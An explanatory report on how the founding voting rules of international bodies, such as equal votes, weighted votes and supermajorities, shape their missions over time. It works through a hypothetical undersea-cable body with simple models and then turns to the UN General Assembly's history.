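# How founding voting rules shape the long-run mission of international technology bodies

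## What voting rules and missions are, and how each can change

States set up international organisations by treaty to do a task together, such as sharing out radio frequencies or inspecting nuclear plants. The founding treaty, which may be called a charter, constitution, statute or articles of agreement, sets out the organisation's purpose and how its members make decisions. Its voting rule specifies who votes, how much each vote counts and how many votes a decision needs. Members who later want to add or drop work must get the decision passed under this rule, which other people wrote for different circumstances. How far does the founding voting rule determine what the organisation does generations later?

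Suppose governments set up two bodies in the same year, each to write technical standards for undersea cables. One gives every member a single vote. The other allots votes by each member's share of cable traffic, so a few countries hold most of them. Fifty years later, membership has tripled, and most of the new members are poor countries with little traffic. The equal-vote body might now spend most of its money training engineers in those countries, while the weighted body still writes cable standards for its big users. But the opposite is also easy to imagine. The big users might have taken the weighted body into satellites because they needed hardly anyone else's agreement, while the equal-vote body stayed with cables because its members agree on nothing else.

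### The rules

Under one-state-one-vote, every member has an equal vote whatever its size, wealth or contribution. In the UN General Assembly, China and Tuvalu each have one vote. In *Voting rights in treaties*, Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) compared the voting clauses of treaties from the League of Nations onwards and found that this is the usual arrangement. The main exception is the European Union, whose single delegate can cast up to 27 votes on behalf of its members under some treaties.

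Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes based on a measure such as financial share or use of a service. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, began with 250 "basic" votes for each member plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota, the sum it subscribes. Under the quotas drawn up in 1944, the United States would have 27,750 votes and Liberia 255. The American quota was 5,500 times the Liberian one, but because every member received the same number of basic votes, the American vote was only about 109 times as large.

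Voting rules set how many votes a decision needs, as well as who holds them. A simple majority is more than half. A supermajority is a higher threshold, such as two thirds or 85 percent, and it creates a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision. Unanimity requires a formal vote in which every member votes in favour, or at least none votes against. Under consensus, members adopt a decision without voting because none formally objects. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, calls consensus a type of informal unanimity, since one dissenter can force a vote. He thought it less obstructive than formal unanimity because members broadly share the organisation's goals and know that the voting rules will protect their vital interests if talks break down.

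Large organisations usually delegate much of their management to a smaller board, and some charters reserve seats on it. Five states have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and each can veto substantive decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. Under its Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next board, along with the leading member of any region those ten leave out. The full membership elects 22 more. On the IMF's Executive Board, a director casts the votes of all the countries that elected him as a single block, so a small country that disagrees with its director cannot vote separately.

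A charter can also sort members into separate chambers, each with some power to block a decision. In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-seabed mining, a proposal can fail even when two thirds of the members favour it, if most of one chamber opposes it. In *Voting rules in international organizations*, Posner calls the variety of such rules "bewildering". Most charters combine several, with one threshold for routine business and others for money, membership or amendments.

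### The written rule and the daily practice

Many international bodies have the power to vote but seldom use it. Formal votes are rare at the IMF and the World Bank. One study that Zamora cites describes how the Bank's management and a few major shareholders settled the capital increase of 1959, which the other members then "rubber-stamped". Bodies with equal votes may also avoid voting. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, gave each party one vote, but the parties negotiated important trade questions among themselves instead of voting on them.

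There is a reasonable argument that the written voting rule hardly matters. McIntyre's *Weighted Voting in International Organizations* (1954) describes an "invisible weighting" that favours the states with the largest interest under any voting arrangement. Outvoting these states gains little if the organisation depends on them to carry out the decision. In 1973, the political scientists Cox and Jacobson compared states' influence across a range of organisations and found much the same ranking in all of them, with rich Western democracies at the top.

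Even when delegates decide by consensus, they bargain with a possible vote in mind. The Dutch lawyer Schermers wrote, "Consensus is strongly influenced by the legal rules on voting." A delegate who would lose a vote has reason to settle early, and one who could block it has reason to hold out. This seems right, but it makes the rule's effect hard to measure, because a record of unanimous decisions may reflect either real agreement or a minority that expected to lose and gave in.

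### What counts as a mission, and as a change of mission

In this report, an organisation's mission means what it is for, as shown by its legal purposes, its programme of work, its spending and staff, and its powers.

Legal purposes are the easiest to find and often the least informative. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (2020) list six, from exchange stability to the growth of trade, and require the Fund to follow them in all its decisions. The United Nations Charter is far broader, and the General Assembly may discuss any matter within its scope, including peace, economics, health, culture and human rights. A body with purposes that broad can hardly stray outside them, so it would pass a test of faithfulness based only on the legal text, whatever it did.

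A body's programme of work shows more about its mission than its formal statement of purposes does. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunication standards. Its Plenipotentiary Conference of all member states meets every four years and, under the ITU Constitution, is responsible for general policy, the strategic plan and the financial limits. Members can use those documents to change the organisation's direction substantially without amending the article on purposes. Spending and staffing help show whether the programme is being carried out, because a planned task with neither money nor staff will not get done.

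A body's powers can change while its subject stays the same. The UN General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, although it approves the UN budget and divides the cost among members. The ITU's Radio Regulations are binding treaties. Where a safeguards arrangement applies, IAEA inspectors have a right of access to places, data and people. If the cable body moved from advising on standards to fining operators who broke them, its subject would still be cables, but its mission would be quite different.

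Mission drift is a lasting shift in a body's actual work away from its founding purposes, without a formal amendment of those purposes. The term does not imply that the shift is bad. Authorised change is a change of mission that members make by amending the charter or adopting a new treaty. For example, the IMF's first amendment, in force from 1969, gave the Fund the power to create special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that members can exchange for currency. The IAEA's members have amended its *Statute* three times, but only to change the make-up of the Board. The article on objectives has not changed since 1956, so any change in the Agency's mission since then has happened without an amendment to that article.

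Drift is not always easy to tell apart from a generous reading of a body's stated purposes. One of the ITU's purposes is to promote "a broader approach" to telecommunications in the global information economy and society, and a delegate could fit nearly any digital project under it. Whether such a project counts as drift is partly a matter of judgement, so it helps to look at a body's money and powers as well as the wording of its mission.

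Changes to a mission also differ in direction. The cable body broadens its mission if it keeps writing standards and adds training for engineers. It replaces the mission if it stops writing standards and becomes a training agency. It narrows the mission if it once did both and drops one. If the charter still lists standards but the committee has not met for a decade, the body is neglecting its mission. Neglect is the easiest change to miss because it requires no decision.

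Voting rules can also change. UN members enlarged the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. IMF members raised the threshold for changing quotas from four fifths of the votes to 85 percent. Voting power can also shift without an amendment. The IMF's 250 basic votes came to about 11 percent of the total on the 1944 quotas, but that share shrank as quotas grew, until an amendment in 2011 fixed the share at 5.502 percent. The founders of the Asian Development Bank had avoided this problem by setting the share at 20 percent in their original agreement. Maggi and Morelli point out in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that bodies have also switched between unanimity and majority voting. A claim about the founding rule is therefore a claim about the first charter, and the rule in force decades later may differ.

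### Where the rules came from

Early international organisations decided by unanimity because, on the older view, no decision could bind a sovereign state without its consent. Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate at the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, still held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous." The League at first required unanimity for important questions, but in practice it increasingly used procedures that allowed a majority to decide.

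The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries already used majority voting. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note that draws on Zamora for this history, gives three reasons: unanimity was impractical, the delegates were often experts who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did, and the unions' authority was so limited that states were willing to give up their vetoes. If states accepted majority rule because a union's mission was narrow, broadening the mission later weakens their reason for accepting it, even if every vote along the way followed the rules.

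The earliest case of weighted voting Zamora found is the commission for navigation on the Rhine, set up in 1804, which weighted the votes for its chief inspector. The International Institute of Agriculture later let states choose their own class of contribution and, with it, their number of votes. After the First World War, commodity organisations adopted weighting, which suited them because they had narrow functions and could use exports and imports as an obvious yardstick. Such a yardstick may help tie a body to its task, since a weight based on coffee exports makes little sense for decisions about cocoa, though the IMF's members applied their existing weights to special drawing rights when they created them.

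At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, the founders of the IMF and the World Bank tied votes to economic strength, which they estimated with a formula for the IMF. Most UN agencies instead gave members equal votes and required special majorities for sensitive matters. The United States wanted weighted votes in some bodies, but for many that only make recommendations, the State Department preferred equal votes with high thresholds.

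Decolonisation then brought many new members into the equal-vote bodies. In 1964 developing countries secured the creation of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which had formal political blocs, as an alternative to GATT. By the late 1970s they made up 116 of its 154 members. During the 1970s they also pressed for more votes at the IMF and World Bank. When the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) was founded in 1976, they asked for one-state-one-vote but didn't get it, and said they would keep fighting for it everywhere. The compromise gave 600 votes to each of three groups: the rich countries, the oil exporters and the other developing countries. The last group held a third of the votes, though it had pledged only about $9 million of the roughly $1 billion total, less than 1 percent.

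In an earlier attempt, in 1966, developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create a UN Capital Development Fund under their own control. It failed, partly because rich countries disliked the voting structure and withheld their money. But developing countries did not always reject weighted voting, which suggests the dispute was at least partly about which countries held more votes. Equal voting was never a serious prospect for the Asian and African development banks, and when Arab states founded their own monetary fund, Saudi Arabia and Algeria together held a quarter of its votes.

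According to Forethought's summary of Blake and Payton's data set, about 45 percent of its 266 organisations use majority voting, 35 percent require unanimity and 20 percent use weighted votes. A 1971 study of 80 governmental organisations, which Zamora cites, found that strict thresholds and weighted votes were most common in bodies that decide matters vital to their members. So if a body with weighted votes keeps the same mission for fifty years, the rule may be the reason, or the founders may have chosen the rule because they wanted to protect that mission.

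### Four charters compared

The table gives the formal rules now in force in four organisations. None of them gives special protection to its article on purposes, which members can amend by the same procedure as most other articles. The IMF requires every member's acceptance to change three provisions, but its purposes are not among them. The charters differ more in whom an amendment binds. An amendment that meets the threshold applies to every member of the UN (under *Chapter XVIII* of the Charter), the IMF and the IAEA, including those that opposed it, although an unwilling IAEA member may leave. An ITU amendment takes effect only among the states that ratify it.

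| Body | Votes | Ordinary decisions | Higher thresholds | Amending the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations General Assembly | One per member | Majority of members present and voting | Two thirds of those present and voting on "important questions", including peace and security, the budget and new members | Two thirds of all Assembly members, then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |
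| IMF | Equal basic votes (5.502 percent of the total), plus one vote per 100,000 SDRs of quota | Majority of votes cast | 70 or 85 percent of total voting power on listed matters; 85 percent for quota changes | Approval by the Board of Governors, then acceptance by three fifths of members holding 85 percent of the votes; all members for three provisions |
| ITU | One per member state | More than half of delegations present and voting, under the Union's General Rules | Two thirds of member states to admit a state outside the UN | Two thirds of accredited delegations with the right to vote, then ratification |
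| IAEA General Conference | One per member | Majority of members present and voting | Two thirds of those present and voting on finance and on suspending a member | Two thirds of those present and voting, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |
| IAEA Board of Governors | One per Board member | Majority of those present and voting | Two thirds of those present and voting on the size of the budget | Comments on proposals before the Conference votes |

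## How a voting threshold decides whether a mission can move

In the earlier example, a body writes standards for undersea cables and gives each member one vote. Its possible missions lie on a line from 0 to 10. At 0 it only writes cable standards. At 10 it also trains engineers, pays for networks and regulates satellites. Each member has a preferred point on the line and likes a mission less the further it lies from that point. Any member may propose a new mission, and the members then vote on whether it replaces the current one. If the proposal gets too few votes, the current mission stays.

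A mission is stable if no group with enough votes to change it would prefer a different one. If the possible missions lie on a line from narrow to broad, the current mission is stable when the members who want a broader one and the members who want a narrower one each fall short of the voting threshold.

### Equal votes

Suppose five founders prefer missions of breadth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Under a simple majority they need three votes, and they settle on 3, because only two of them want a broader mission and only two want a narrower one. Then four new members join, who prefer 7, 8, 8 and 9. A majority is now five of nine, and the four newcomers and the founders at 4 and 5 all want something broader than 3. The mission moves to 5, where four members want more and four want less. This is the broadest mission any founder wanted, even though no founder has changed its mind and the newcomers are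 still a minority.

A two-thirds threshold, six votes of nine, would not have kept the mission at 3 either, because the same six members still want something broader. But they now need all six votes, which makes the founder at 4 the pivotal member, whose support decides whether a proposal passes. That founder prefers 4, so it gains from any move that stops short of 5 and is equally well off at 3 and 5. The mission therefore ends up somewhere between 4 and 5, depending on who makes the proposals. Any mission from 4 to 7 is stable under this rule, so the newcomers could have kept the mission at 7 if it had started there, even though they cannot move it there from 3.

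Kwiek's *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* finds a similar shift of power in a committee that chooses between two options and keeps voting, at a cost, until one has enough support. The median voter decides the outcome under a simple majority, but voters with more extreme views decide it under a supermajority.

The threshold also affects how soon the mission moves. Under a simple majority, the mission leaves position 3 when the second newcomer joins. Under a two-thirds rule, it stays there until the fourth joins. If seven of nine votes were required, it would not move at all, because the founders at 1, 2 and 3 would form a blocking minority. A supermajority therefore protects a mission only while it has enough defenders to block a change, and new members can end that protection even if every defender stays and votes the same way.

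Higher thresholds also make a change harder to undo. If all four newcomers leave, the founders return the mission to 3 under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, they need four of their five votes to narrow the mission, and only three of them want anything narrower than 4, so a mission that has reached 4 stays there.

Unanimity keeps the mission at 3, because any change would make the founder who prefers 3 worse off. It would also have preserved any other mission between 1 and 9.

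### Weighted votes

If the founder at 2 now has 20 votes, the other four founders 12.5 each and the newcomers 7.5 each, the total is 100. The newcomers are four of the nine members but hold only 30 votes. Under a weighted majority, the newcomers and the founders at 4 and 5 together have 55 votes, enough to move the mission off 3. It stops at 4 because the members who favour going further hold only 42.5 votes.

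With an 85 percent threshold, the mission stays at 3. More than 15 votes can block a change, and the founder at 2 has 20, so it can stop a broader mission alone, as the United States can stop a change of quotas at the IMF. But it cannot move the mission to 2, where it wants it, because only the founder at 1 would support that. If it later came to favor a broader mission, the founders at 1 and 3 could still block the change with their combined 25 votes.

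| Rule | Needed for a change | Stable missions | Where the mission goes from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 members | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 of 9 members | 4 to 7 | Between 4 and 5 |
| Unanimity | 9 of 9 members | 1 to 9 | Stays at 3 |
| Weighted majority | More than 50 of 100 votes | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted, 85 percent | 85 of 100 votes | 2 to 8 | Stays at 3 |

A body's mission can drift without any vote breaking the rules if its charter sets a higher threshold for amendments than for ordinary business. If the cable body adopts its programme of work by simple majority but needs seven votes of nine to amend its purposes, the programme moves to 5 while the charter stays at 3.

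### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. The member with 50 can win with either of the others, but those two can't win without it. So the member with 49 votes has no more influence than the member with one.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts a number on this. List every group of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without it. Let $c_i$ be the number of winning groups to which member $i$ is critical. Its index is its share of all such cases:

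$$\beta_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

In the example there are three winning groups: the first member with the second, the first with the third, and all three together. The first member is critical to all three groups, and the second and third are critical to one each. Their indices are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, although their votes are 50, 49 and 1. If the threshold rises to 85 and the votes stay the same, the third member's vote never matters, and the first two have half the power each.

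At high thresholds, the index can give a member that is able to block every decision a score below its share of the votes. In the weighted cable body with its 85 percent rule, the founder with 20 votes is critical to all 15 winning groups, each of the other founders to 13 and each newcomer to 7. The 20-vote founder's index is only 15/95, or about 16 percent, because almost everybody's vote is critical under such a rule. The index also treats every group as equally likely to form, so predicting where a mission will go requires knowing the members' preferences as well.

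### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

Founders might accept majority rule, even if it lets newcomers move the mission, because a higher threshold makes agreement slower. Posner and Alan Sykes treat the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time spent and opportunities lost in getting enough states to agree. Exploitation costs are what a state loses when others outvote it. Raising the threshold increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs.

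*Lit review of some international organisations*, a forum version of Forethought's research note, quotes at length an argument about voting thresholds. Under unanimity, every decision must leave every state at least as well off as before, which protects everyone but stops many useful projects. Suppose a training programme would bring six members $2 million each and cost the other three $1 million each. The group would gain $9 million, but the programme fails unless the six compensate the three, and such payments are expensive to arrange. States that would gain from the programme can also hold out for a payment of their own. Majority rule solves both problems but allows projects that leave the group worse off. If five members would gain $1 million each and four would lose $3 million each, the programme passes, though the group loses $7 million.

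The same threshold can therefore suit one mission and not another. When a body sets cable standards, almost every member gains from having a common standard, so an outvoted state loses little. When the body begins to spend money on some members at the expense of others, an outvoted state loses more. The Council of the International Seabed Authority needs unanimity to distribute benefits, but not for most other substantive decisions. Posner and Sykes think this makes sense because the more a decision is purely about dividing money, the greater the risk of expropriation and the less harm deadlock does.

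They also predict lower thresholds in groups of similar states and groups of patient states, and they expect rich states to be more patient. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 developed countries, does not fit this prediction well because it decides by unanimity. Forethought's explanation is that OECD members mostly agree, so requiring unanimity slows them down little.

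Posner and Sykes find all existing systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy, so that a state with a lot at stake can outweigh several that hardly care. They concede it may be too unusual for governments to adopt soon.

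### Voting on the voting rule

A founding threshold can protect a mission only if later members leave it alone. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) work out which voting rules would last if members could use them to vote on the rules themselves. In their model, each voter knows how likely they are to favour change on future questions, but not what those questions will be. Each prefers the threshold that will most often produce the result they want. A rule is "self-stable" if no other threshold can win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

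One of their examples has ten voters. Four are cautious, with a 1 percent chance of favouring any given change, and six are reformers, with a 99 percent chance. The cautious voters would like a threshold of eight votes and the reformers a threshold of four. The reformers don't want it lower than four because, when only three people support a change, each reformer is slightly more likely to oppose it than support it. A simple majority of six doesn't last, because the six reformers can vote to lower it to four. But four doesn't last, because the four cautious voters are then enough to raise it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are stable.

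In another example, with five voters, Barbera and Jackson find that no threshold is stable, because some group always wants to change it and has enough votes to do so.

They propose requiring a separate, higher threshold for changing the voting rule. Majority voting on ordinary business, with unanimity for any change to that rule, is stable in every group they consider. A two-thirds threshold for changing the rule is not always enough, because in a group of five cautious voters and eleven reformers, the reformers have just over two thirds of the votes and can lower the threshold for ordinary business.

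California's two-thirds vote requirement for school bonds lacked this protection, because a simple majority could change it through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 percent of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55 percent. The cable body would have the same weakness if its charter required unanimity to change the mission but only a majority to change the threshold. The founder at 5 and the four newcomers could lower the threshold and then broaden the mission.

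These results are for bodies with equal votes and a fixed membership, so they don't apply directly to the IMF or to a body whose membership triples. But they suggest looking at a charter's amendment clause before its ordinary voting rule.

### When members can ignore the result

No outside authority can make an outvoted state carry out a decision. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rules states would still obey. In their basic model, a joint project works only if all $N$ members take part. Each then receives a benefit $B$. Taking part costs supporters $\theta_L$, which is less than $B$, and opponents $\theta_H$, which is more. If someone could enforce the result, the best threshold would be the smallest whole number of votes that is at least

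$$N \times \frac{\theta_H - B}{\theta_H - \theta_L}$$

If each of nine members receives a benefit of 1, and the cost is 0.4 for each supporter and 2 for each opponent, the formula gives 5.6, so the best threshold is six votes. With six votes in favor, the supporters gain 0.6 each, or 3.6 in total, and the three opponents lose 1 each, or 3 in total. With only five, the supporters would gain 3 in total and the four opponents would lose 4.

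Without enforcement, an opponent can save $\theta_H - B$ by refusing to take part. It will comply only if it has more to lose from the end of future cooperation:

$$\theta_H - B \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U$$

Here $U$ is what cooperation is worth to a member in an average round, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much governments care about the next round compared with this one. In the example, an opponent saves 1 by refusing. If cooperation is worth 0.1 per round, $\delta$ must be at least 0.91. Below that, outvoted members would refuse, and unanimity is the best rule the group can sustain.

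In this model, if requiring six votes of nine doesn't work, an intermediate threshold such as eight doesn't either. A higher threshold reduces the number of members who lose a vote, but each loser still saves just as much by refusing. The best rule is therefore either the original threshold or unanimity.

Maggi and Morelli conclude that majority rule is easier to sustain in bodies that make decisions often and whose member governments are stable. It is also easier when members have similar preferences, because they gain more from cooperating under majority rule and so have more to lose by breaking it. For some values of $\delta$, the weight governments give to the future, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on technical ones. Payments to the losing side also help sustain majority rule, unless governments care too little about the future.

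This matters because members have to pay for the mission. A majority can vote to move the cable body from 3 to 5, but the founders at 1 and 2 may refuse to fund the new training programme. The body's official mission would then be broader than the work it does.

Maggi and Morelli also extend the model to bodies that admit new members. They find that such a body may switch from unanimity to majority voting as it grows, but should never switch back. However, they assume that newcomers are no different from founders and that nobody can foresee which side of a future question they will be on. The cable body doesn't fit these assumptions, because its newcomers are all known to want a broad mission. When states differ in lasting ways, Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best rule would often give a veto to those with least to lose from a break-up, but they don't prove it. *Inducing Cooperation through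 Weighted Voting and Veto Power* analyses unequal groups formally and similarly concludes that groups with the weakest incentive to cooperate should get extra weight, and that some may need a veto if nobody can enforce decisions. A founder's veto may therefore be worth having even when it holds back the mission, if the founder would otherwise leave.

### What each rule predicts

If the model is right, the histories of real organisations should show the following patterns.

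- Under one-state-one-vote with a simple majority, the mission follows the median member. It should change soon after the membership does, and change back if the membership does.
- With equal votes and a supermajority, the mission should hold until its defenders are too few to block, then move part of the way. Later majorities will find it hard to reverse the change.
- Under unanimity, the formal mission should hardly change, even when most members want it to. States that want new work should take it elsewhere or pay for it separately.
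- Under weighted majority voting, the mission should follow the members with the most votes. New members matter little unless they bring money, or whatever else determines the weights.
- With weighted votes and a very high threshold, a large member can hold the mission in place alone but needs others to move it.
- Under consensus, the result depends on what happens when talks fail. Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, and some provide for consensus as well. Where members can call a vote, consensus should produce roughly what the vote would. Where they can't, it should work like unanimity.
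- With a small board and reserved seats, the mission should follow the board's median member. If the founders at 1, 2 and 3 had permanent seats on a board of five and the newcomers at 8 filled the other two, a simple majority of the board would keep the mission at 3.

### What the line leaves out

When a mission can vary in more than one way, every version of it may lose a majority vote to some other version. Suppose three states are choosing between standards, training and inspection as the body's main task. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers training, then inspection, then standards. The third prefers inspection, then standards, then training. Two of the three prefer standards to training, two prefer training to inspection, and two prefer inspection to standards, so whichever task the body chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

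Whoever controls the agenda can then decide the outcome. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that parliaments choose among options through a series of yes-or-no votes in a set order. If the three states first compare standards with training, standards wins and then loses to inspection. If they first compare training with inspection, training wins and then loses to standards. The last option to enter always wins if everyone votes sincerely. Agenda control also matters when the options lie on a single line. In the nine-member body, the founder at 5 would accept a move from 3 to almost anywhere short of 7, so a newcomer who could make one final proposal could get nearly 7 by simple majority. The mission settles at 5 only if members can keep making proposals.

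Members may also trade votes. The founder at 3 might accept a broader mission in return for support on something it cares about more, which could move the mission even under unanimity. In *Repeated Majority Voting*, Macé and Treibich (2024) find that when a committee votes many times, members sometimes vote against their immediate preference to serve the group's long-term interest. In either case, a state's votes don't reliably show which mission it wants.

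The model also leaves out staff, and adding them changes the effect of a high threshold. Suppose the secretariat interprets its mandate broadly and moves the work from 5 to 7. Under a simple majority, the five founders can order it back. Under a two-thirds rule they need a sixth vote, and the newcomer at 7 won't give them one. Under unanimity, any one member who likes the change can block its reversal. So a higher threshold makes it harder for members to change the mission but can make it easier for staff to change it, at least if funding continues. If the budget needs approval every year, unhappy members have another way to stop the staff.

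Finally, states can leave. Posner and Sykes argue that easy withdrawal helped make equal voting tolerable in GATT, since a member that felt exploited could quit. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. They see the right to leave as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy. The threat of exit can restrain a majority, particularly if the unhappy members pay most of the bills, but actual exit can have the opposite effect. If the founders at 1 and 2 leave the cable body once its mission reaches 5, the median of the seven remaining members is 7, and a simple majority will move the mission there.

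## One vote per state in the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly is the closest real-world counterpart to the equal-vote cable body. It has kept the same voting rule since 1945, while its membership has grown from 51 states to 193.

### The rule

Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but "important questions" need two thirds. These include peace and security, the budget, elections to the UN's main councils, and the admission and expulsion of members. Abstentions don't count, so if 40 of the 193 members abstain, 77 votes are enough for an ordinary resolution and 102 for an important one.

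A simple majority can add subjects to the list of important questions, so the threshold partly depends on who has the majority. In 1961 the United States persuaded most members that any change in who held China's seat, then occupied by the government in Taiwan, was an important question. In 1970, according to a United Nations record of the Assembly's practice, 51 states voted to give the seat to the People's Republic and 49 voted against, with 25 abstentions. The proposal failed because it lacked a two-thirds majority. A year later the United States lost the preliminary vote on the threshold by 59 to 55, and the Assembly then seated Beijing by 76 votes to 35. That was just over two thirds, but members did not know the result when they voted on the threshold. A simple majority could remove the high threshold, which is the weakness Barbera and Jackson describe.

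Most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, but the Assembly can bind members on the UN's own affairs, above all the budget. Under Article 22 it can also create new subsidiary bodies without a treaty or ratification. *General Assembly reforms to strengthen its effectiveness* traces the equal vote partly to the great powers' wish for a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives. If that is right, they accepted equal votes because the Assembly could do little to them. The budget was the exception, since a majority of states could vote to spend money that came mostly from a minority.

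### How the electorate changed

The great powers could have kept the General Assembly small. *Membership* explains that a new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. Cold War rivalry kept many applicants out until 1955. A compromise that December admitted 16 states at once, and after that most newly independent countries joined without opposition.

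The table shows the number of members at the end of each year, based on the admission dates in *Membership* and the United Nations' list. The regional columns leave out Japan, Israel, Turkey, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. The last column is based on every member voting.

| Year | All members | Africa, Asia and the Pacific | Latin America and the Caribbean | Both groups together | Votes for two thirds |
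|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | 11 | 20 | 31 (61%) | 34 |
| 1960 | 99 | 45 | 20 | 65 (66%) | 66 |
| 1975 | 144 | 80 | 27 | 107 (74%) | 96 |
| 2026 | 193 | 106 | 33 | 139 (72%) | 129 |

By this count, developing countries had more than half the votes from the start. At the end of 1960 they were one vote short of two thirds, and they passed two thirds in October 1961, when Mauritania and Mongolia joined. If the count leaves out Cyprus and communist Mongolia, they passed it in 1962. African, Asian and Pacific states passed half on their own in December 1963, when Kenya and Zanzibar joined. The 2026 figure includes some rich countries, such as Singapore and Qatar.

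The 1945 majority did not vote as a bloc, because the Latin American governments usually voted with the United States in the early years. Infoplease's *United Nations* links the end of the clear American majority to the point when Afro-Asian states came to hold more than half of the seats. In 1964 most Latin American governments joined them in a caucus called the Group of 77. The new majority therefore came from founders changing sides as well as from new members, whereas the founders of the cable body never changed their minds.

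The day after Kenya and Zanzibar joined, the UN General Assembly (1963) voted to enlarge the Security Council and reserve five of its ten non-permanent seats for African and Asian states. The vote was 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, and China was the only permanent member to vote in favour. All five permanent members had to ratify the amendment, and they had done so by 1965. In a message included in the U.S. Senate (1965) hearing record, President Johnson described the amendment as bringing the Council into balance with the larger UN membership. The amendment left the permanent members' vetoes intact, which probably made it easier for them to accept.

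### What the majority built

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples* (1960) called for immediate steps to transfer power to the peoples of all remaining colonies. It passed that December with 89 votes in favour, none against and 9 abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and the United States. The next year the Assembly set up a committee to follow up on the declaration, and the committee still meets. But colonial governments decided when to leave, and Portugal held Angola and Mozambique until 1975.

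Developing countries next turned to trade. In December 1964 the Assembly, without taking a vote, made UNCTAD, their alternative to GATT, a permanent body. Two years later the Assembly founded the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) to help poorer countries build up manufacturing. Both bodies still exist. UNCTAD does research, and its talks helped win lower tariffs for developing countries' exports in the 1970s, but states kept their binding trade negotiations in GATT and later the World Trade Organization. UNIDO became a separate agency with its own treaty in 1985, and the United States left it in 1996.

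The most ambitious project was the New International Economic Order. In May 1974 the Assembly adopted a declaration and a programme of action without a vote. They called for better commodity prices, easier access to technology, control over multinational companies and each state's full sovereignty over its natural resources. The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States followed in December, and this time the rich countries contested the text. In committee, the United States asked for recorded votes on every draft and amendment (United Nations, *1648th meeting*, 1974). The committee rejected one amendment by 71 votes to 20, with 18 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, while France, Italy, Japan and Canada abstained.

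Little of this programme took effect. States agreed on a common fund to steady commodity prices, but it opened only in 1989 and stayed small. The charter also said that a state nationalising foreign property should settle compensation under its own law. In 1977 the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy, ruling on Libya's seizure of American oil companies' assets, declined to treat that article as binding law, partly because the main industrial countries had not supported it. The majority could set up offices, staff them and fund them from the regular budget, and those offices have lasted, but it couldn't make an outvoted state open its markets or accept new rules on property.

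None of this required amending the Charter's purposes, because the Assembly was already responsible under Article 13 for promoting cooperation in economic and social fields. The change therefore shows in the Assembly's programme and spending.

### The reply of the states that paid

By the 1980s the United States was paying a quarter of the UN's regular budget and had one vote on how to spend it. In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that cut the American payment to 20 percent of the budget until members' votes on budget matters were proportional to their contributions.

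Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly when its arrears reach two full years' dues, unless the failure to pay was beyond its control. The Kassebaum cut withheld only a fifth of each year's dues, so the United States would have taken ten years to reach the limit if it had paid the rest on time. The Assembly had also avoided enforcing the rule in 1964, after the Soviet Union passed the limit by refusing to pay for peacekeeping. It avoided voting for almost the whole session, which is why UNCTAD's founding has no vote count. In 1965 the United States stopped pressing for enforcement and said that it might one day withhold money itself. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* names the United States as the leading defaulter.

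Formally weighting votes would have required amending Article 18, and developing countries had more than enough votes to block an amendment. Instead, in December 1986, the Assembly agreed that the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which had 21 member states, would consider an outline of each budget in advance and decide by consensus. The resolution reaffirmed Article 18, so a two-thirds majority could still pass a budget over American objections. In practice, a large contributor on the committee could now hold up the outline, and the budget grew little in real terms over the next decade. Congress eased its conditions in 1987.

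Maggi and Morelli's model, in which outvoted members refuse to take part, fits this episode well. The majority kept its formal power but used it much less in return for funding. Contributors could also use earmarked funds to pay for work they liked.

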